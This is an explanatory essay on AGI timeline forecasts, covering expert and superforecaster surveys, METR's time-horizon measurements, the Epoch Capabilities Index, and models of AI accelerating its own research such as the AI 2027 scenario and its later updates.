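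LEAP's method of asking people to predict the panel's opinion led to a mistake in 2025. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose "rapid". The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal explained why a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who confidently predicts that a candidate will get 45% of the vote in a two-way race thinks the candidate has almost no chance of winning. The institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question in the eighth wave doesn't have this problem, because panellists gave a probability that the majority would agree.

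Critics also complained that the "slow" scenario was too advanced. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030, whereas Metaculus forecasters did not expect a general household robot until mid-2032. One of the institute's researchers replied that panellists only had to choose the closest scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Experts who disagree that much about what AI can do now are likely to have different capabilities in mind when they forecast the same date.

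### Forecasters who follow AI closely

People who choose to forecast AI give earlier dates. In February 2026, nearly 2,000 forecasts on Metaculus averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. They use the four-part definition of AGI that includes robotics. Samotsvety, a team of unusually successful superforecasters who have studied AI in depth, gave about a 28% chance by 2030 under the same definition. However, that forecast dates from 2023 and is not fully independent of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, because Eli Lifland is a leader of both groups.

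Superforecasters with less interest in AI have given much later dates. In a 2022 tournament, 33 of them gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048 under the Metaculus definition. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave a 13% chance by 2070 in a follow-up survey, which defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the economy. They gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. All these forecasts came before ChatGPT's release. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2047, after the same adjustment for the chance that it doesn't come this century.

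It isn't clear how much to trust the earlier dates from people who follow AI closely. They know more about AI, but people who already think AGI is near are more likely to spend their spare time forecasting it.

### Forecasts that events have tested

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but the same groups have made many forecasts for 2025 and 2026. The table draws on Todd's review, LEAP's eighth wave, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers LEAP's fourth wave in late 2025. The time horizon in the third row is the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that AI completes with 80% success.

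| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems with known answers) | Todd, more optimistic than most of the panel: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (competitive programming) | Median expert: 14% in 2026; 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
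| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large by October 2026 |

The panel's forecast for the time horizon had almost come true before the survey ended. When panellists began answering on 20 April, the record time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the research organisation METR added Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, which doubled the record.

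Some of these misses are less dramatic than they look. A score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro meant five correct answers out of 15, and earlier models had together solved three of those 15. But the errors on benchmarks were all underestimates of progress. An earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

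Todd suggests that forecasters fall further behind every year if they expect a low score to keep rising by the same number of points. When a score is low, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because each is a doubling. A forecaster who sees the first rise and expects another two points next year will therefore guess too low. Todd made this mistake in early 2025. He was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

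The largest forecasting error was about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. These are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. By October, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

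The LEAP panel did much better, though its question was easier. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first white paper, the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. All of those answers are compatible with a solution in 2026, but few forecasters expected one so soon. Todd, who expected faster progress on benchmarks than most forecasters did, gave a solution a 7% chance by December 2027. He thought AI might be good at hard problems with known answers but still lack the insight to find new answers.

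Forecasters correctly expected the economy to change little by now, and they don't expect it to change dramatically soon. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues questioned economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. Even if AI progressed rapidly, only the AI specialists thought economic growth might exceed 4% a year.

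### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Forecasters who frequently update their predictions have changed direction in the past two years. Between early 2025 and February 2026, Metaculus's dates for AGI shifted later by two years. The AI Futures Project's dates also shifted later in that period, and by February 2026 its members expected AGI between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

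The project's dates moved slightly earlier again in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expects the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Members of the LEAP panel have also raised their expectations. Among those who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected impact of AI by 2040 on Silver's scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

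A good forecaster's revisions can change direction. If forecasters who use all the available evidence could predict which way their next revision would go, they should make that revision now. By this standard the AI Futures Project looks unbiased, but its dates have moved by years within months, so the latest one is not very stable either.

The AI Impacts surveys look worse, because their date for "all tasks" has moved earlier in every round, by one year, then 13, then five. If anything, it should have moved later, since each year that passes without the milestone rules out the earliest possibilities. This pattern suggests that researchers have reacted too slowly to evidence and that their next date will be earlier than 2042. However, each round had different respondents, and not every forecast moved earlier. Respondents in later rounds expected 15 of the 18 narrower tasks from the 2016 survey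 to take longer than the 2016 respondents had thought.

### Whether the AGI dates are too late as well

If panels underestimated progress on benchmarks, they may be underestimating progress toward AGI for the same reasons. A panellist who assumes steady progress when progress compounds will make a larger error over 24 years than over one. The results in mathematics weaken a common reason for expecting a long wait, the belief that AI could only solve problems whose answers people already knew. LEAP's eighth wave came before those results, so the 2050 date doesn't reflect them.

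There is also a good case that the AGI dates could still be right. Benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks, and companies train their models on similar tasks. LEAP's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, including management, teaching and social work, where software cannot check most of the work. A panellist could have been wrong by decades about mathematics and still be right that AI will not meet this standard until 2050. By spring 2026 the panellists had seen AI beat several of their benchmark forecasts, but they kept a late date for AGI. Perhaps they were stubborn, but they may have thought that the benchmarks had little bearing on when AGI would arrive.

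The sizes of the errors support a position between these two. Researchers expected a Millennium-level result to take about 29 years, and it took less than two. Todd expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and AI had reached 94% 13 months after he made the forecast. Revenue passed the superforecasters' figure at least five months before the date they gave, a much smaller error, and the errors on GDP and jobs were negligible. Forecasters have been most wrong about work that a computer can check and least wrong about the wider economy, and AGI as LEAP defines it depends on both.

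If the panel's waiting times are twice as long as they should be, the 24 years from 2026 to the median date of 2050 become 12, and the median moves to 2038. If they are four times too long, the median moves to 2032, and the date by which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving moves from 2039 to 2029. The median itself would move to 2029 only if the waiting times were about eight times too long. All of these figures still assume that AGI arrives this century. A large correction to the panel's dates would therefore support a substantial chance of AGI within three years, but only an enormous one would make its arrival by then more likely than not.

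LEAP could eventually provide a better test, because the same people forecast both benchmarks and AGI. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panellists who were most accurate on such questions and examine their beliefs about other topics. If those panellists also expect AGI much sooner than their colleagues, the panel's median deserves less weight.

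## Extending the trend lines of benchmark scores

A forecaster can also start from measurements instead of opinions, by plotting AI's results on one kind of test over several years and extending the line to see when it reaches a level that would matter. Most such forecasts use a chart from the research organisation METR, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. If the trend continues, then by 2027 or early 2028 AI will manage some software tasks that take a skilled person a month. It is much less clear how close AI would then be to the harder milestones.

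### How METR measures a time horizon

Scores on ordinary benchmarks approach their maximum too quickly to show a long trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which the best model scored 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. Scores have since stayed at around 90%, and they can't rise much further because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Newer tests are harder, but nobody knows by how much, so their scores can't be used to extend the same trend line.

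METR's solution was to collect tasks of very different lengths and rate each one by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The shortest take a few seconds, such as answering a question about the syntax of a programming language. Speeding up a program for testing trades on past data, without losing any of its functions, takes about eight hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. METR then gives a model much the same instructions and tools, and lets it try each task six times. Software scores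 the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve) to the model's successes and failures. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success *p* is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and METR picks the values of *h* and *k* that best match the results. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours. Its 80% horizon is about half an hour, the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

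The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster. Their chance of success also differs between tasks of the same length. When GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours, it always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at each of the rest.

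### The readings since 2019

METR introduced the method in March 2025. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. All the readings in the table except the last come from Lee.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
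| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55) |

The trend has become steeper. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. The time horizon still doubled every 196 days over the whole period, but it had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Some of this steepening came from the choice of tasks, since the old collection gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for older models (by 57% for one version of GPT-4) and raising them for newer ones (by 55% for GPT-5).

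The scale may also have exaggerated the speed-up. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Models made that easier gain between GPT-4 and o1, so the chart probably shows too much progress in 2023 and 2024.

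This can't explain the growth since then. The horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 16 hours about a year later. That is four doublings at roughly three months each, all above the easy stretch. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a blog post from March 2026, describes how a forecaster misjudged this period. The older trend pointed to a horizon of just under 20 hours at the end of 2026. The forecaster allowed for some speed-up and guessed 24 hours. About a month later, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was measured at around 12 hours, and the forecaster decided that 24 was too low.

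When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Since then the readings have been harder to interpret. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that public models' AI research abilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites Todd's estimate that the strongest available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based this estimate on Anthropic's internal capabilities index and did not test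 models on tasks of that length.

### A worked extrapolation

This calculation starts from a time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026. A work-month of about 167 hours is 10.4 times as long, or about 3.4 doublings away. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings away.

The dates then depend on the doubling time. A doubling time of 3.5 months (about 107 days) lies between METR's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, and seven months is the original trend. At 3.5 months, the horizon reaches a work-month around March 2027 and a work-year in spring 2028. At seven months, it reaches them in early 2028 and spring 2030. The table repeats the calculation for other starting values. Its last row uses the 80% horizon, which was 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos, and assumes that it grows at the same pace, as it has so far.

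| Horizon in March 2026 | Work-month, doubling every 3.5 months | Work-month, doubling every 7 months | Work-year, doubling every 3.5 months | Work-year, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | June 2027 | October 2028 | July 2028 | November 2030 |
| 16 hours | March 2027 | March 2028 | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| 32 hours | November 2026 | August 2027 | December 2027 | September 2029 |
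| 3.1 hours (80% success) | November 2027 | July 2029 | December 2028 | August 2031 |

Halving or doubling the starting value moves every date by one doubling time, which is three and a half months at the faster pace and seven at the slower one. The whole interval for Mythos, from 8.5 to 55 hours, covers only 2.7 doublings, so going from one end to the other moves the dates by about nine months at the faster pace and 19 at the slower. Similarly, METR calculated in 2025 that a tenfold error in the horizon would shift the dates by only about two years.

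For forecasts of the next two to three years, the doubling time matters more than whether Mythos was really at ten hours or at 30. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the distance to the target. Choosing seven months over 3.5 delays the projected date for reaching a work-month by one year and a work-year by two.

### Why the long readings are uncertain

METR has few tasks that are hard enough for the newest models. Its January collection contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it can do. When a model solves some of the hardest tasks, METR can't determine the upper end of the range. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimated horizon for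 Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours, the figure he remembered, to eight or 20.

Longer tasks would solve this, but they are expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to do such a task. By the time METR has collected these tasks and timed people on them, models may be able to do them.

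Critics also object to the people METR timed. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers, and thinks the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The sample affects the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. If the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates above by four to eight months. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

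ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias, that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If so, the longest tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR's figures suggest, and the horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

The trend since 2019 is fairly solid, but any single reading above about ten hours is rough. This makes the most recent pace hard to judge, because two rough readings a few months apart are compatible with almost any doubling time. For example, the 50% horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 16 or more for Mythos, but their uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely.

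### What a month-long horizon would and wouldn't mean

An AI that succeeds half the time is useful only if somebody can easily tell its successes from its failures. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a chart of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all, which he regards as the main weakness of current AI. If the Mythos horizon is 16 hours at 50% and about three hours at 80%, the formula above gives roughly 70 minutes at 90% and half an hour at 95%. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99%, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. It expects those horizons to grow at a similar rate, in which case requiring higher reliability would delay the forecast dates but not indefinitely.

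The tasks also cover a narrow range of work, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field where the horizon is a tenth as long is 3.3 doublings behind, so if it improves at the same rate, it will reach any given horizon about one year later at the faster pace and two years later at the slower one. Marcus thinks the chart gives no reason to expect that Mythos could, for example, watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly.

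Even among software tasks, METR's are unusually clean. A program scores the result, the AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when software checked it. People also start METR's tasks with no background on the project, so their times are closer to a new contractor's than to those of an engineer who knows it. Naam estimates this difference at up to tenfold, and thinks the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is even larger and growing. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours, although Mythos had reached 16 hours on METR's tasks months earlier.

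The judgement-heavy tasks in METR's November update are a step towards measuring what the older chart leaves out. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But Newsroom America also reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier models were clearly below it. AI is improving at this work too, though METR has too little data so far for a trend line.

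Another difficulty is that nobody knows what horizon would amount to AGI, or even to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, even though a working day lasts eight hours. One forecaster may think that an AI with a work-month horizon could run most research projects, since people can divide a long project into month-long pieces, while another may think that research depends on experience built up over a decade. If SAR needed a horizon of ten work-years, the same calculation would give spring 2029 at the faster pace and spring 2032 at the slower one. If SAR depends mainly on research taste, which METR's older tasks barely test, no point on the trend line corresponds to it.

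Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made a similar objection in 2025, when many readers took METR's chart to show that AGI would arrive within five years. It argued that the study had little to do with AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That evidence has since weakened. A one-hour horizon in March 2025 that doubled every seven months would reach a work-month only in mid-2029, but measurements since then put that date one to two years earlier.

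### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the speed-up of 2024

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to avoid relying on one collection of tasks. Examiners use the same idea to compare pupils who have sat different exams. If enough pupils have answered some of the same questions, a statistician can estimate every pupil's ability and every question's difficulty together, on one scale.

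Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a companion index of mathematics tests. A model with ability *A* answers a question of difficulty *D* correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A model has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and *s* controls how sharply its chances improve as its ability rises above that difficulty. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes it comparable with the ECI. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a steady rise in the ECI means exponential growth in the horizon.

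In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's horizon, the mathematics index, and an index from a programming test called WeirdML. For each, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date and checked how well they predicted results over the following six months. It then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This is stricter than checking which curve best fits past data, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

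On every measure except WeirdML, a single straight line fit poorly. Two separate lines fit best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which rely on test-time compute. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. The line for reasoning models started with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the line for older models. Epoch AI got similar results when it corrected for companies now releasing models more often, which can make progress look faster than it is.

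WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't concentrated their training on that kind of problem. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. But the other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, so the 2024 speed-up is well established only for work that can be checked, and it may not extend much beyond that.

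How long the speed-up can last depends on its cause. Several changes came at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more processing power for each answer. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside commentary on METR's January update, calculated that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning many times over while that spending is a small part of the budget, but once it becomes a large part, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

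Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact growth rate, because several curves that bend upwards predicted the data almost as well as the two lines. A straight line and a gentle upward bend differ little over six months but could differ a lot over three years, and the existing data can't show which is right.

### Whether progress sped up again in 2026

Forecasters disagree most about the latest part of the chart. Some think progress has accelerated a second time since late 2025. Others see a single jump when Anthropic produced Mythos, with the same pace before and after. A single jump would make sense if Mythos's gains came from being larger than its predecessors, because a company can't make another big increase in model size until it can afford to.

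A one-time jump in scores and a lasting increase in the rate of progress are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and one model adds a further ten, so the index rises 25 points that year. Anyone who extends that year's line will expect another 25 points the next year, but if the jump was a single event, the index will rise only 15. It takes several more releases to see whether the new models lie on a steeper line or on one parallel to the old.

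Zvi Mowshowitz never believed in the single jump, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he accepts that the released models alone are consistent with one. Marcus saw little sign of even a single jump. In May he pointed to a chart by Naam on which Mythos, whose time horizon had caused alarm, was close to the existing ECI trend. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described excited talk of a "takeoff" that same weekend, based on a measurement that METR itself called noisy.

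Naam accepts that Anthropic's released models have improved faster, but attributes much of this to the company catching up with its rivals. While a company is catching up, its models can improve faster than the industry's best without speeding up progress at the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much of it came from the help of AI itself.

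The best evidence for a second speed-up comes from unreleased models. Anthropic's internal version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump.

The short dates in the worked example don't depend on who is right about 2026, because its doubling time of 3.5 months is the pace METR had measured by January, before Mythos. If Mythos was a single jump and the doubling time then returned to seven months, the horizon would still reach a work-month in early 2028, but not a work-year until 2030. If the horizon is now doubling every seven or eight weeks, it would reach a work-year around March 2027.

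## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Someone who extends a trend line assumes that progress will continue at its recent pace. Many forecasts for the next two to three years add a feedback loop in which AI does part of the work of improving AI, so each better model helps its makers build the next one sooner. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) could follow the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) within months if the loop is strong, or after a decade or more if it is weak.

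### The mathematics of the loop

The simplest version uses a formula from the economics of research. Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can achieve with a given amount of computing power, and let *E* be the effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of S = k · E^λ · S^(−β)

The growth rate is the percentage by which *S* rises in a year, and *k* is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.5, a company needs four times the effort to double the growth rate. β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become once researchers have found the easy ones.

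As long as people do all the research, *E* rises only as fast as companies can hire. When AI does the research, improving the software also improves the workforce, so *E* rises with *S*. If *E* is proportional to *S*, the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β), so growth speeds up when λ is greater than β and slows down when λ is less than β.

Suppose the first doubling of *S* takes six months. If λ exceeds β by 0.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) take 35 months. If λ equals β, they take 60 months. If β exceeds λ by 0.2, they take about ten years. With λ above β by 0.2, the formula gives infinitely good software after 46 months, which can't happen, so the gains must eventually run out. A forecaster therefore has to judge how far the loop would run as well as whether it would speed up.

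Researchers call the first case a software-only singularity if it happens without more computing power. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has built several models of it. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed that AI had fully automated AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

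### How the slowest part of the work limits the rest

Until AI can do all of the research, *E* can't rise in proportion to *S*. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 80% of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days become eight, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed a factor of five.

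By Amdahl's law, if AI does a fraction *f* of the work, the overall speed-up can't exceed a factor of 1/(1−f). The limit is 5 when AI does 80% of the work, 20 when it does 95% and 100 when it does 99%, so automating the last few percent raises the limit far more than automating the first 80%.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies the argument to programming. He reasons that if researchers originally spent half their time on work other than coding, and extra code can't replace that work, faster coding can at most double output. Wiblin points out that as coding gets automated, it also becomes a smaller part of what staff at AI companies do. He thinks automation of some of the remaining messy work could lag by many years. An Automated Coder might therefore speed up research much less than its programming skill suggests.

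### *AI 2027* and the criticism of its model

The best-known forecast built on this loop is the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, AI at a fictional company called OpenBrain takes over the company's coding, then its research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The scenario then splits into two endings, depending on whether the company keeps racing or slows down.

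*AI 2027* describes one concrete future, and its authors did not expect every detail to come true. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the scenario's account of the goals its AIs develop. The scenario's dates were also earlier than its authors' median forecasts. The model behind it gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than the Automated Coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he suspected that the model contained mistakes.

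The blogger titotal, who later found the error in the LEAP survey, published a long criticism of that model in June 2025. titotal objected mainly to its assumptions about how METR's time horizon would grow. In 45% of the simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and titotal thought there was little evidence for such a curve. The horizon on such a curve becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, whatever its starting value.

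For example, suppose the first doubling takes five months and AI needs ten doublings to reach the milestone. It gets there after 33 months. If today's AI were a thousand times worse, it would need 20 doublings and get there after 44 months, only 11 months later. With steady doublings, the delay would be 50 months. So in these simulations, the date depended much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on how good AI was at the start. In every simulation, AI's help with research brought the date forward further.

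### Later dates, and grades for the scenario

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with the AI Futures Model, which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than before. Much of the change came from one revised assumption, that AI would speed up research less in the years before it could do all of the coding.

The new model splits progress into two phases. AI first automates coding, and then its research taste improves until it exceeds that of the best people. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings, the second phase speeds itself up without further automation of coding. The model's median time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence was about five years, but Lifland's own estimate was two. His estimate is shorter mostly because he expects AI to also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which the model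 leaves out.

The new model was also sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon curve. It has 33 parameters, according to Kwa's METR note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Changing only the one that controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* accepted much of this objection and gave most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or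 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

That date depends on the starting value for uplift, which nobody has measured well. If uplift was 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated for themselves in April, the same calculation gives September 2027. At 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, it gives spring 2030.

Kokotajlo also extrapolated the time horizon and company revenue, and all three methods gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, which he took as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the authors set each method's parameters by judgement and say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

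Meanwhile the authors were comparing the scenario with events. They first estimated that progress was at 65% of the scenario's pace, but this figure averaged very different measures. Second Thoughts pointed out that it mostly reflected indicators like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Revenue at the leading companies was at 80% of the predicted level, but uplift, which drives the feedback loop, was at only 17%. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

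In August the authors raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. A percentage doesn't capture some of the scenario's errors. In the scenario, the Chinese government had brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this.

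### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, METR published its estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. Lifland and colleagues converted this into an AI-driven acceleration factor of 1.7, which makes sense if the causes of acceleration multiply. AI then contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15, for a product of 2. If the causes added instead, AI's 80% of the extra speed would give a factor of 1.8.

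The choice between 1.7 and 1.8 matters much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's part.

Making progress 1.7 times as fast requires much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power, so extra labour has diminishing returns. If the pace of progress rises with the fourth root of labour, AI would have to multiply the company's research labour about eightfold.

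This puts AI-driven acceleration an estimated five months ahead of the scenario. The result need not contradict the August grade, which averaged many measures, because this comparison uses only one. That measure had been the furthest behind and is now ahead, probably because of both a better source of evidence and a real change at Anthropic.

The authors then used six methods to estimate when SAR will arrive.

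| Method | What it extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent improvement in AI's research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Employees' own estimates of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per capability point | The growing gain in research speed from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | July or December 2027 |
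| Davidson's toy model | The feedback loop, given a software-only singularity | Sometime in 2027 |
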